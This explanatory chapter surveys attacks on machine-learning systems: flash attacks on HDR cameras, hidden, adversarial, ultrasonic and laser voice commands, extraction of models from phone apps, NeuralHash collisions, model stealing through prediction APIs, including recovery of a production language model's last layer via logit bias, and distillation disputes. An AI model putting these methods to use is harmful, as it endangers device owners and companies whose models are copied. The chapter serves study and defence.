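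Suppose a camera takes exposures of 1, 4 and 16 milliseconds, and a grey wall gives readings of 10, 40 and 160. Dividing each reading by its exposure time gives a brightness of 10. If a flash adds 80 to the longest exposure and misses the others, that exposure gives a brightness of 15 while the others still give 10. The camera's software must then combine conflicting measurements, and the result depends on how the maker designed it. The attacker needs only a pulsed light aimed at the lens and doesn't have to know the camera's exact timing.

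The researchers tested eight cameras, mostly in low light with the light source 2 metres away. They compared the pulses with a steady light and with flashes at random frequencies to separate the effect of timing from ordinary glare. On an iPhone 16 Pro, 50.0% of frames were at least 80% darker than under the steady light, and 24.9% were at least 80% darker than under random flashes. On a Wyze Battery Cam Pro, a home security camera, the figures were 33.7% and 33.5%. Some other cameras produced brighter pictures instead.

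Those percentages overstate the attack's strength, because the comparison pictures had a bright light shining into the camera. On the Wyze, the typical brightness was 68.2 under the steady light and 9.0 under the pulses, but it was only 11.2 with no light at all, so the attack mostly left a dark scene dark. The Wyze still switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten trials with the pulses and in none of the 20 with the other lights. HDR can't account for all of the darkening, because a camera that wasn't using it also had many frames that were at least 50% darker, though few that were 80% darker.

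The team also parked a car with a comma 3X, an add-on driver-assistance device, and placed the light 3 metres in front of it. In 23.0% of frames, the area around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker than without the light. The display normally showed a green path on a clear road and a red one when something blocked the way, but under the pulses it showed neither. The team didn't examine the device's internal decisions or test it in a moving car. On the phone, the effect weakened sharply with distance and under even modest room lighting, so a burglar would need to get close to a camera at night.

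Training a detector on more pictures would do little about this, since the information is missing from the picture. Domeke and colleagues instead propose discarding any exposure that disagrees with the others before combining them. In their own HDR software, this caught the spoiled exposure in all 756 night-time tests without rejecting a good one, and it cut the typical error in brightness from 60.46% to 12.60%. The tests always spoiled the longest of three exposures, which is easier to handle than a real camera, where the flashes could fall on any of them.

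## Voice assistants

A smart speaker listens continuously for a wake word, such as "Alexa", and then carries out the command that follows. That command can come from anyone within earshot or from a television.

### From sound to action

Sound moves a thin membrane in a voice assistant's microphone, and the microphone converts the movement to a voltage. An amplifier increases the voltage, a filter removes frequencies too high for people to hear, and a converter turns the result into a series of numbers called samples.

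*Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) describes what the software typically does next. It discards silence and frequencies outside the range of the human voice, then cuts the rest into frames of about 20 milliseconds. It reduces each frame to a short list of numbers, called features, that describe the strongest frequencies. A model, now usually a neural network, converts the features to likely transcriptions, and the software uses grammar to choose between them. The assistant then matches the chosen text to an action, such as making a call or unlocking a door. Some assistants also check whether the wake word was in their owner's voice.

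Attackers can interfere at several of these points. Ultrasound and laser light exploit the microphone, mangled speech exploits the detail that the features leave out, and computed changes to a recording exploit the network. A copied voice can also pass the owner check.

### Commands that sound like noise

Nicholas Carlini began attacking speech recognition in 2015 as a doctoral student at Berkeley, according to Communications of the ACM's *Hidden Messages Fool AI*. His group was studying wearable devices, which it expected people to control by voice, and turned to home devices when Amazon's Echo speaker became popular. Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues at Georgetown University were also thinking about wearables, because many are too small for a keyboard. Their paper *Cocaine Noodles* proposed the first mangled commands in 2015. The title is a phrase that Google Now, then Google's assistant, often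 misheard as "OK Google".

The Georgetown program used coarse settings to calculate the features of a spoken command, then built a new sound from those features, adding noise in the process. The new sound kept most of what the recogniser used but lost much of what people rely on. Two of the researchers each listened to about 500 candidates, and the team chose the best with help from paid listeners. All the chosen commands worked on a Samsung Galaxy S4 with loudspeakers about 30 cm away. More than 95% of listeners understood the original "OK Google" perfectly, but transcriptions of the mangled version included "cookie coo coo" and "People hall". The team imagined somebody playing such sounds in a lift to make passengers' phones open a malicious web page.

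The two universities then worked together on *Hidden Voice Commands*. They tested the method on two phones about three metres from the loudspeakers, with recorded background noise from places such as a casino and a shopping mall.

| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, mangled | People, normal | People, mangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
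| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

People found the distorted version of the command "Call 911" easier to understand than the normal one. The researchers had thought the distorted version was unintelligible, but they already knew what it said, which made it hard for them to judge whether other people would understand it. The phones recognised none of the commands from more than 3.5 metres away.

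Carlini and colleagues also attacked CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, with full knowledge of how it worked. Sphinx uses an older statistical method rather than a neural network, comparing each frame of audio with stored profiles of speech sounds. A speech sound normally lasts about a dozen frames, but Sphinx can recognise one from far fewer. The attack therefore used as few as four frames per sound, which people find much harder to follow.

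The first versions worked as audio files but failed when played through a loudspeaker. The team therefore had the program play each attempt, record it, and correct for the difference, 50 times. One command took 32 hours to make. Sphinx recognised it in 82 of 100 plays from half a metre away in a quiet room, while only one of 377 transcriptions by listeners had the right meaning. However, Carlini later said that anyone in the room could hear the noise and would know something was going on.

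The team trained a detector on normal and mangled speech, and it caught 99.8% of the commands made without knowledge of the recogniser. It had not been trained on commands made for the Sphinx recogniser, and it caught only 69.3% of those. The team warned that an attacker might also design commands to get past the detector.

### Computed changes to a recording

In November 2017, Carlini turned to DeepSpeech, a speech-recognition network whose code Mozilla had published. He told Communications of the ACM that he broke it in 15 hours. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes how to alter a recording so that it sounds almost the same but DeepSpeech transcribes it as any phrase the attacker chooses.

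An image classifier gives one label per picture, but a speech recogniser has to produce a whole sentence from audio that doesn't mark exactly when each letter occurs. DeepSpeech divides each second into 50 frames. For each frame, it assigns a probability to every letter, to a space, and to a blank that means "nothing new here". The software turns a sequence of these symbols, one per frame, into text by merging repeated letters and then removing the blanks. Many sequences can therefore produce the same phrase, and the phrase's probability is the sum of the probabilities of those sequences.

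Suppose a recording has three frames and the attacker wants the word "no".

| Frame | n | o | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Five sequences give "no": nno, noo, n–o, –no and no–, where the dash is the blank. Their probabilities are 0.084, 0.126, 0.210, 0.042 and 0.036, which add up to 0.498. The error is −ln(0.498), or 0.70. The gradient measures how each sample in the recording affects that error.

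Like Szegedy's search on pictures, the program looks for a small change that gives a low error, in this case for the attacker's phrase. It keeps the loudest point of the change below a limit. Each time it finds a change that works, it lowers the limit and tries again, until it can't find a quieter change that works.

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings of speech and chose ten wrong phrases for each. Their attack altered the recordings so that the speech recognition system transcribed the exact phrase every time. On average, the added sound was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, with a peak about one thirty-fifth as high, which they compare to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. Each attack took about an hour on one graphics card, or an average of a few minutes when they ran ten attacks at once.

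Researchers could make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, with changes 20 decibels quieter than the music. Making it output no text when someone was speaking was easier, and the changes could be more than 45 decibels quieter than the speech.

The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, could make a transcription wrong but couldn't produce a chosen phrase. In attempts to produce one, the error fell at first and then levelled off. Carlini and Wagner took this as preliminary evidence that the linear explanation of adversarial images doesn't apply to speech.

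The attack required DeepSpeech's weights, and the researchers had to give the network the altered file directly, because playing it through a loudspeaker and recording it again destroyed the effect. Making the changes 10 to 15 decibels louder let them survive added noise or MP3 compression, but the researchers did not get them to survive being played and re-recorded.

*Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) describes an attack that doesn't require knowing the network's design or weights. It produced the intended label in 87% of attempts. The target was a speech classifier, which has a simpler task than DeepSpeech because it only chooses a label.

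### Songs that carry commands

In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid commands in pop, rock, rap and soft music, which could reach many people through radio or YouTube. They designed the changes with full access to Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser that uses a neural network. They added random noise while searching for changes that would work when the songs were played aloud, so that the commands had to survive the kind of distortion a loudspeaker and a room produce. Athalye's team similarly designed the turtle to work from many camera angles.

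The team knew of no product that used Kaldi, so as a substitute it recorded the songs with an iPhone 6S from 1.5 metres away and passed the recordings to Kaldi. Across two commands and three loudspeakers, the success rates ranged from 60% to 96%. These rates appear to be the percentage of words recognised correctly, as in the team's tests with files, rather than the percentage of commands that worked in full.

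The change to the song also had to be much louder for the commands to work when played through loudspeakers. It had less than 4% of the song's power when the team gave Kaldi the files directly, but about 70% in the versions for loudspeakers. On average, 65% of listeners noticed something abnormal in those versions, and 40% attributed it to the loudspeaker or something like radio noise. None of the 204 people in the study could make out a word of the hidden commands.

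Some of the songs also worked on software from iFLYTEK, a Chinese company whose recogniser the team could not inspect. When the team played the songs through a loudspeaker, iFLYTEK's phone keyboard recognised "open the door" and "good night" every time, but never "airplane mode on". A YouTube video with a hidden command worked from up to half a metre away. The keyboard only typed the commands and did not act on them. None of the songs the team tried worked on DeepSpeech without further changes.

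Yuan and colleagues reported the problem to iFLYTEK and were still waiting for a reply when they published. They suggested transcribing each recording twice, the second time with 30% fewer samples per second, and rejecting it if the two texts differ. At the lower sampling rate, the loudspeaker attack's success rate fell to 8%, while the recogniser still transcribed 91% of genuine commands correctly. An attacker who knew about the check could search for a recording that works at both sampling rates, but the team didn't test this.

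Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, made the changes harder to hear by placing them under louder parts of the speech. This method uses auditory masking, in which a loud sound stops people from noticing a quieter one close to it in pitch. The success rate stayed at 100% for files, and a listening study confirmed that the changes were effectively imperceptible. The team also made changes that still worked in a realistic simulation of a room, which is an easier test than a real room.

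### Ultrasound that becomes speech

People can't hear frequencies above about 20 kHz, and a phone's microphone circuit is supposed to filter them out. In *DolphinAttack* (2017), Zhang, Yan and colleagues at Zhejiang University used ultrasound to deliver commands anyway. This worked because the microphone distorts the sound before the filter can remove it.

An ideal microphone produces a voltage proportional to the incoming sound. A real one adds a small squared term. If s(t) is the sound at time t, the output is roughly

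A · s(t) + B · s(t)².

The attacker takes a recorded command, m(t), and uses it to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone of frequency f, called the carrier. The transmitted sound is

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft).

All of its frequencies are close to f, so nobody hears it. But cos² of an angle equals half of 1 plus the cosine of twice the angle, so the squared term becomes

B · s(t)² = (B/2) · (1 + m(t))² · (1 + cos(4πft)).

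The filter removes the part with cos(4πft), which is at about twice the carrier frequency. This leaves (B/2) · (1 + 2m(t) + m(t)²), which includes B · m(t), the original command.

If the command is a plain 2 kHz tone and the carrier is at 25 kHz, the loudspeaker emits tones at 23, 25 and 27 kHz, all inaudible. Squaring creates new tones at the differences between these frequencies, including 2 kHz, which passes through the filter as an audible tone would. The m(t)² term also produces a weaker tone at 4 kHz, which distorts the command slightly, but speech recognisers can usually still recognise it.

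The researchers tried this on phones, computers, a smart speaker and a car, using laboratory equipment that produced 125 decibels at 10 cm. They measured the greatest distance at which each device recognised every word of a command, and the greatest distance at which its wake word worked, if it had one.

| Device | Assistant | Command | Wake word |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | Siri | 175 cm | 110 cm |
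| Amazon Echo | Alexa | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | Siri | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| Samsung Galaxy S6 edge | S Voice | 36 cm | 56 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | Siri | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| Audi Q3 | built-in | 10 cm | not tested |
| iPhone 6 Plus | Siri | failed | 2 cm |

Phones with the same assistant differed widely, which suggests that the microphone and its circuit matter more than the recogniser. At a fixed distance, an Apple Watch carried out the command "turn on airplane mode" every time with office noise, but only 30% of the time with street noise. A portable version of the attack, made from a phone and less than $3 of extra parts, worked from up to 27 cm away.

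Turning up the volume can reveal the attack, because loudspeakers and air also distort very loud ultrasound and can make the command audible. According to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), a later attack used an array of ultrasonic loudspeakers instead of one and worked on Alexa and Google Now from up to 7.6 metres.

### Laser light that becomes speech

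*Light Commands* (2020) describes an attack that uses a laser instead of sound. The attacker aims the laser at the microphone's opening and varies its brightness in step with a recorded command. The light warms the microphone's membrane and the air around it, which expand and contract as the brightness changes. This can move the membrane much as a sound wave would, so the microphone produces the voltage of a spoken command. The exact physics was still uncertain when the paper was published.

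The attack worked on products that used Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant and Facebook's Portal, in some cases from more than 100 metres away and through a clear glass window. This is far beyond the range of the ultrasound attacks, so an attacker could be in the building across the street. But the attacker needs a clear line of sight to the microphone, so a speaker facing away from the window is much harder to attack. The researchers also found weak security in the systems behind the assistants, which let them use the commands to reach connected locks and cars.

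In both DolphinAttack and Light Commands, the microphone delivers what looks like an ordinary recording of a command and the neural network transcribes it correctly, so neither attack depends on a flaw in the network. More training on altered speech would therefore help little, unless the network learned to detect traces that the ultrasound or laser leaves in the recording. Zhang and colleagues found such traces between 500 and 1,000 Hz, and a simple classifier sorted all 14 of their test clips correctly, but that test is too small to show how well it would work in people's homes.

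### Checking whose voice it is

An assistant that accepted commands only from its owner would resist many of these attacks. Speaker verification compares a new voice with a stored one, much as face unlock compares faces. Google and Apple both offered it as an option by 2016. It is less convenient on a smart speaker that a whole family shares, because each person has to train it.

DolphinAttack (2017) tested how well Siri on an iPhone 4s could distinguish its owner's voice from others. The team trained Siri on a synthetic voice from Google, then played "Hey Siri" in 89 other synthetic voices, and 35 of them (39%) woke the phone. The team also assembled the phrase from pieces of other words in the owner's voice, such as "city" and "carry", and Siri accepted both versions. An attacker could therefore use a recording in which the owner never says "Hey Siri". Siri checked only the wake phrase,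 so the command that followed could be in any voice. The owner's voice in this test was itself synthetic, and both voice cloning and verification have changed a great deal since 2017, so the 39% does not indicate how current phones would perform.

An attacker can also add a computed change to a recording that raises its similarity score with the target's voice while it still sounds like someone else. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, tried this on eight speaker-verification models. They trained a network to imitate how a loudspeaker and microphone distort sound, and designed the changes to survive that distortion. This raised the success rate by an average of 17.8 percentage points, and at least 33.5% of the attacks still worked after real playback. Their detector missed 11.2% of attacks when set to reject the same share of genuine speech.

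### Repairs, and assistants that skip the transcript

In 2016, Carlini and colleagues knew of no device that defended against hidden commands. They considered having the device beep or flash a light after each command, which is easy to add but useless if the owner is out or has stopped noticing. Requiring the owner to solve a spoken puzzle before the device obeys would be safer in principle, but Google's speech recogniser solved more than two thirds of the audio puzzles from one popular service.

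Better microphones would stop the ultrasound attack at its source. The iPhone 6 Plus resisted it well, but the newer iPhone 7 Plus did not, so the protection was probably a side effect of the parts Apple used. New microphones would not protect the devices already in people's homes.

Some newer assistants send audio directly to a language model, which can respond without first writing a transcript. The weaknesses in the microphone remain, because the model still receives what seems to be a spoken request. Yuan's double check also becomes harder to use. Two transcripts of the same recording should match, but a language model can word its answer differently each time, so a difference would not reliably indicate an attack. An assistant could instead compare the actions it is about to take, and ask for a PIN before it unlocks a door or spends money.

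## Models copied from phone apps and cloud services

A phone must store a neural network's weights to run it offline. The app's maker can encrypt the weights, but the phone has to decrypt them before using them, which gives the phone's owner a chance to copy them. A network on a company's server is harder to copy because customers see only its answers, although those answers can reveal enough to copy it, as happened with the Proofpoint filter.

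A copy saves a competitor the cost of training. It also gives an attacker white-box access, so they can design attacks on the copy and then use them on the original.

### Networks inside Android apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found machine-learning models in 1,468 of them. In 602 of those (41%), the models were not encrypted, so anyone could copy them by unpacking the app. To identify encrypted files, the researchers measured how unpredictable each file's bytes were, on a scale from 0 to 8. An encrypted file looks random and scores almost exactly 8, while most unencrypted model files scored between 3.5 and 7.5. Encryption was least common on Google Play, where 26% of the apps with models encrypted them, compared with 59% and 66% in the Chinese stores.

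The team then tried to recover encrypted models from apps running on its own phones. Programs call a standard function to release memory they no longer need. The team used a common testing tool to add code that copied large blocks of memory just before their release. By then the app had usually decrypted the whole model and left it in memory. The team recognised models by traces such as "conv1", a typical name for a network's first layer.

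This worked in 18 of the 29 apps whose models the team managed to start (62%). The team had picked 82 apps, but couldn't start the models in many of them without something it lacked, such as a local bank account. App makers often buy models from the same few suppliers, so the 18 successes exposed models used in 347 apps. The team deliberately used simple methods, and a more skilled attacker would probably recover more.

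Extra layers of encryption didn't help much. One loan app encrypted each model, packed the models together and encrypted the package again, but the models were still unprotected in memory. A malware detector left its model readable but encrypted the list of measurements the model used as input. A copy of the model is useless without that list, but the team recovered the list by intercepting the app's decryption function.

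Many of these models were used for security. Of the 1,468 apps, 872 used liveness checks, and 81 apps shared the same liveness model. A fraudster with a copy could test fake videos against it in private, though Sun's team did not try this. Theft can also be profitable in itself. One supplier charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for a licence to use its models offline.

Sun and colleagues contacted 12 companies, and five replied. One had not known its models could leak, and another had not realised what a leak could lead to. Two said they had no practical way to prevent leaks. The fifth, whose encrypted models the team had extracted, began work on stronger protection.

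### Attacks through a public original

An attacker who has a network's file may still be unable to get its gradient. Phone apps often store networks in a format designed for running them, not training them, and standard attack programs can't calculate gradients from it. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, got around this by looking for the public network that each app's network came from. Many app makers retrain only the last layers, so an attack that works on the public network may also work on the app's network.

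The team extracted 267 networks from Android apps, all in Google's TensorFlow Lite format. After removing 182 duplicates, it compared the other 85 with networks in Google's public library. It calculated the structural similarity of two networks as twice the number of layers that matched in order, divided by their combined number of layers. If one network has 30 layers, the other has 32, and 28 match, the similarity is 56/62, or about 90%. By this measure, 43 of the 85 were more than 80% similar to a public network.

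For ten of these, the team altered pictures using 11 standard attacks on the matching public network, then tested them on the app's own network. On average, 23% of the pictures fooled the app's network without looking altered to two human judges. Only 7% did when the team designed the attacks on a randomly chosen public network. The attacks worked better on networks that had kept more of the public network's weights. The team measured this as the longest run of layers with identical weights in both networks, divided by the total number of layers. This is apparently the similarity given in the table.

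| What the app's network identified | Similarity to the public network's weights | Success using the matching network | Success using a random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiled fruit | 30% | 4% | 0% |
| Flowers | 47% | 10% | 0% |
| Plants | 75% | 27% | 15% |
| Pokémon characters | 97% | 45% | 20% |
| Skin cancers | 98% | 57% | 31% |

*Smart App Attack* (2022) demonstrated attacks on apps that recognise skin cancer, traffic signs and cash. It used only ten pictures per app, so the success rates for individual apps are rough. It is unclear who would attack a skin cancer app, because people who photograph their own moles have no reason to alter the pictures. An attack on a sign or a banknote is easier to imagine, since someone other than the app's user can tamper with the object.

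Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, used a more direct method. They read the weights from the Android file and loaded them, layer by layer, into a copy in a format that supports training, so they could compute the gradient of the app's own network. Attacks designed this way succeeded 72% of the time on ten networks. The earlier method, which used public originals, succeeded 34% of the time on the eight networks whose originals the team could find.

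The same team used these copies to attack iPhone apps. It had found 1,883 networks in 334 iPhone apps, most commonly in Apple's Core ML format, which shows a network's structure but makes its weights hard to extract. But some makers used the same network in the Android version of their app, where the weights were readable. Pictures designed to fool the Android versions also fooled the ten Core ML networks tested 70% of the time. One bird-identification app labelled an Australian magpie as a satin bowerbird.

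Hu and colleagues found an Android twin for 332 of the 1,883 iPhone networks, or 17.63%. This attack applies to only 62 of those, which were Core ML networks with a readable Android version. They made up about a tenth of all the Core ML networks the team counted. The other 270 had the same format on both systems, so their Android twins offered no way around Core ML.

### Apple's photo-matching network

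The best-known neural network copied from a consumer device was Apple's NeuralHash. In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would use NeuralHash to calculate a short code, or hash, for each photo and compare it with an encrypted list of hashes of known abuse images.

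NeuralHash is a perceptual hash, which is meant to stay the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture and to differ when the picture shows something else. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so resizing a picture would be enough to prevent a match. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) describes how NeuralHash works. The software shrinks the photo to 360 by 360 pixels, and a network with 1.8 million weights converts it to 128 numbers. The software then calculates 96 different weighted sums of those numbers and records a 1 for each positive sum and a 0 for each negative one.

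In a smaller example, the network produces two numbers, a and b, and the hash has three bits.

| Weighted sum | Original photo (a = 0.60, b = −0.20) | Slightly brighter copy (a = 0.62, b = −0.18) |
|---|---|---|
| a + 0.5b | 0.50, so 1 | 0.53, so 1 |
| −0.5a + b | −0.50, so 0 | −0.49, so 0 |
| 0.3a + b | −0.02, so 0 | 0.006, so 1 |

The original's hash is 100 and the copy's is 101. The third sum is so close to zero that a tiny change to the photo flips the bit.

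Apple had already released the network in its software, although the checking system was not yet in use. Within two weeks of the announcement, a programmer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a way to extract it. Hours later, the researcher Cory Cornelius posted a patch of grey noise with the same hash as a photo of a dog. Anish Athalye, who had led the work on the turtle that a neural network classified as a rifle, published a program that altered an ordinary picture until it had a chosen hash.

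Cryptographers distinguish two problems here, though news reports called both collisions. In a collision, the attacker chooses both of the inputs that share a hash, while in a second preimage, one input is fixed and the attacker has to find another with the same hash. If a 96-bit hash behaved randomly, finding a collision would take about 2⁴⁸ attempts (280 trillion), and finding a second preimage about 2⁹⁶, which is 280 trillion times as many. The grey noise was a second preimage, because it had to match the hash of an existing dog photo. Second preimages are the more serious problem, since an attacker who wants to trigger a false alarm has to match a hash that is already on the list. Two holiday photos that share a hash do no harm if that hash isn't on the list.

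Struppek's team tested how easily an attacker could match existing hashes. It extracted the network from a Mac and rebuilt it in a format that gives gradients. Across 100,000 pictures, the rebuilt version's hashes differed from those of a separately extracted copy by a single bit. The team used the hashes of 20,580 dog photos as a stand-in for Apple's list. For each of 10,000 other pictures, it chose the closest hash on that list and altered the picture to reduce

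the average over the 96 bits of max(0, −sᵢ · yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the weighted sum for bit i, and sᵢ is 1 if the target bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0. Each term is zero once the sum has the right sign. A second term penalised visible changes.

The attack succeeded for 90.81% of the pictures, after an average of 1,190 steps. Many of the altered pictures had patches of odd colour, though these were often hard to notice. Matching the closest of 20,580 target hashes was easier than matching one particular hash, but an attacker who wanted to trigger false alarms could also choose the closest target.

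Apple replied that the extracted network was a generic version, not the final one, and that it had designed the system to cope with false matches. Apple could examine an account's matches only after there were about 30. Its servers would then check reduced copies of the matching pictures with a second perceptual hash, which Apple would keep secret, and people would review any that still matched. To frame someone, an attacker would therefore have to get about 30 altered pictures into that person's iCloud account, fool the second hash without being able to inspect or query it, and then fool a human reviewer. The attacker would also need hashes from the list, which phones held only in encrypted form, but Struppek and colleagues pointed out that someone with a collection of abuse images could calculate some of them.

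These further checks don't prevent evasion, because a picture that doesn't match on the phone never reaches them. Struppek's team changed at least one bit of the hash for every picture it tried, in about five steps on average. A version of the attack designed to alter as few pixels as possible changed an average of 21.5 of the 129,600. Apple could have added near matches to the list, but the attack also succeeded every time when the team required half the bits to change. Mirroring a picture in an ordinary photo editor changed an average of 29% of the bits, and the owner could later mirror it back.

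Apple postponed the plan in September 2021. When it dropped the plan in December 2022, it said children could be protected without companies combing through personal data, which was close to critics' objections about surveillance. Apple did not give the altered pictures as a reason.

### Weights worked out from answers

When a network stays on a server, an attacker can sometimes calculate its weights from its answers. Tramèr and colleagues showed this in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). The simplest case is logistic regression, the type of model in the one-unit mail filter. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, it calculates a probability p from

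ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.

The left side is the log-odds, which anyone can calculate from the probability the service returns. The three unknowns are the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b, so three well-chosen queries are enough to find them.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 62.2% | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 92.4% | 2.5 | w₁ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
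| (0, 1) | 37.8% | −0.5 | w₂ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

An attacker can make an exact copy of this kind of model, apart from rounding. Copying one with 1,000 inputs takes 1,001 queries. Tramèr's team copied such models from Amazon's prediction service, including a digit classifier that took 650 queries.

A service can make copying harder by returning only a label, such as "spam", instead of a probability. The attacker then has to look for points where the label switches. In the example, the label for (0, x₂) switches at x₂ = 0.5, where the log-odds are zero. The attacker can find that point by repeatedly halving the interval between 0 and 1, but each halving takes another query. The switching points reveal only the ratios between the weights. A model with weights of 4 and −2 and a constant of 1 would give the same labels everywhere, so it would be just as useful for designing an attack.

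Deep networks can't be reduced to a short list of equations like these, but Papernot's team needed only a surrogate similar enough that attacks on it would also work on the original.

### The last layer of a language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and his colleagues recovered exact information from much larger networks. A language model's last layer converts a list of internal numbers into a score for every possible next piece of text. The list might have 2,000 numbers, while there are often 50,000 or more scores. Because so many scores are computed from so few numbers, they can't vary freely, and the pattern in them reveals the layer.

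Suppose a model has two internal numbers, u and v, and four possible words, with scores of u, v, u + v and 2u − v.

| Internal numbers (u, v) | Scores for the four words |
|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| (2, 2) | 2, 2, 4, 2 |

The attacker sees only the scores. The third row is 0.4 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, and any further row would also be a mixture of the first two. The attacker can infer from this that the model has two internal numbers. With a real model, the attacker sends thousands of prompts and counts how many lists of scores come back before every new list is a mixture of earlier ones.

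The same lists also partly reveal the last layer's weights. Doubling every weight in the layer and halving the internal numbers it receives would leave the scores unchanged, so the attacker can't tell the two versions apart. The same uncertainty arises if the internal numbers are mixed in more complicated ways and the weights are adjusted to compensate.

Commercial services returned probabilities for only the few most likely pieces of text. But some let customers add a fixed amount to the score of any piece, for example to encourage a particular word. The team used this to push unlikely pieces into the returned list, then subtracted the amount it had added. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gave the full list of scores.

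Recovering the last layers of OpenAI's older models Ada and Babbage cost less than $20. The attack also showed how many numbers each model passes to its last layer, which OpenAI had not published: 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was then widely used, the team found this figure but did not publish it, and estimated that recovering the whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. Google's PaLM 2 was also vulnerable. Both companies changed their services after the team reported the attack, and OpenAI stopped customers from revealing hidden scores by adding amounts to them.

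Recovering one layer doesn't produce a working copy of the model, because the many layers before it stay hidden. The result mattered mainly because researchers had previously extracted exact weights only from much smaller models.

### Rivals trained on the answers

A company can build a competing chatbot without the original's weights by sending the original many prompts and training its own network to produce the same replies. In this method, called distillation, training raises the probability that the new network gives to each word of those replies. The new network's weights are different, but it may pick up much of the original's skill. AI companies routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

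OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models in early 2025, after DeepSeek's inexpensive R1 model had surprised the industry, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI repeated the accusation in a letter of 12 February 2026 to a committee of the US House of Representatives. In the letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI said that Chinese firms used other companies' routing services to get around its access restrictions. It said they had also moved on from collecting models' written reasoning to combining several methods of producing and cleaning training data.

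Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. That is an average of nearly 700 per account, which a busy human customer could also reach, so volume alone would not have exposed most of the accounts. According to Mint's *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats*, Google DeepMind also reported theft of its intellectual property that month, but did not say who was responsible.

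The accusations grew in September. On the 8th, the US National Security Agency and other agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of model distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. Anthropic separately named seven Chinese laboratories. It attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a Hacker News article. The summary also lists stolen credit cards, customers' requests secretly rerouted to Claude, and transcripts bought from resellers.

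DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when Mint's article appeared in late February. The Chinese government responded in September by threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

The figures count messages. They don't measure how much the rival models improved as a result or, as EconoTimes notes, how common the practice is in China. The accusers also have an interest in the matter. Anthropic sells a competing product and, as Semafor points out, has consistently supported export restrictions to slow China's progress in AI. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Mint that China was "in effect, stealing the weights" of the best American models. That is an exaggeration, because distillation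 doesn't reveal the weights, and a network trained on a sample of replies may be much worse at tasks the sample didn't cover.

How far this counts as theft is also disputed. Anthropic says the accounts broke its terms of service and its ban on use from certain regions. But Fortune (2026) questioned where misconduct ends and standard industry practice begins, and Computer Weekly noted that US developers are themselves accused of training on other people's work without permission. Anthropic's stronger argument is that illicit copies of Claude are unlikely to keep its safeguards, such as its training to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. This is plausible if a rival collects only useful answers, since its network would then be trained on few refusals.

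Companies can block suspicious accounts, but they can't hide their chatbots' answers, because customers are paying for them. It is even harder to stop another company from training on purchased transcripts, since every message in them may come from a genuine customer and the company doing the training never has to contact the chatbot.

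## Text predictors and chatbots that repeat private training text

A chatbot's answers can contain passages from its training text, including some that people meant to keep private. This happens through memorisation, in which a network's weights store a passage that someone can later recover. An assistant that reads a user's inbox can also leak mail, but that is a separate flaw, because the mail need not have been in its training data.

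### Why a text predictor stores rare strings

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. After "Mary had a little", it should give "lamb" a high probability. As with the mail filter, its error on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, and its error on a passage is the sum of these. Learning grammar and common phrases lowers its error on most text, including text it has never seen.

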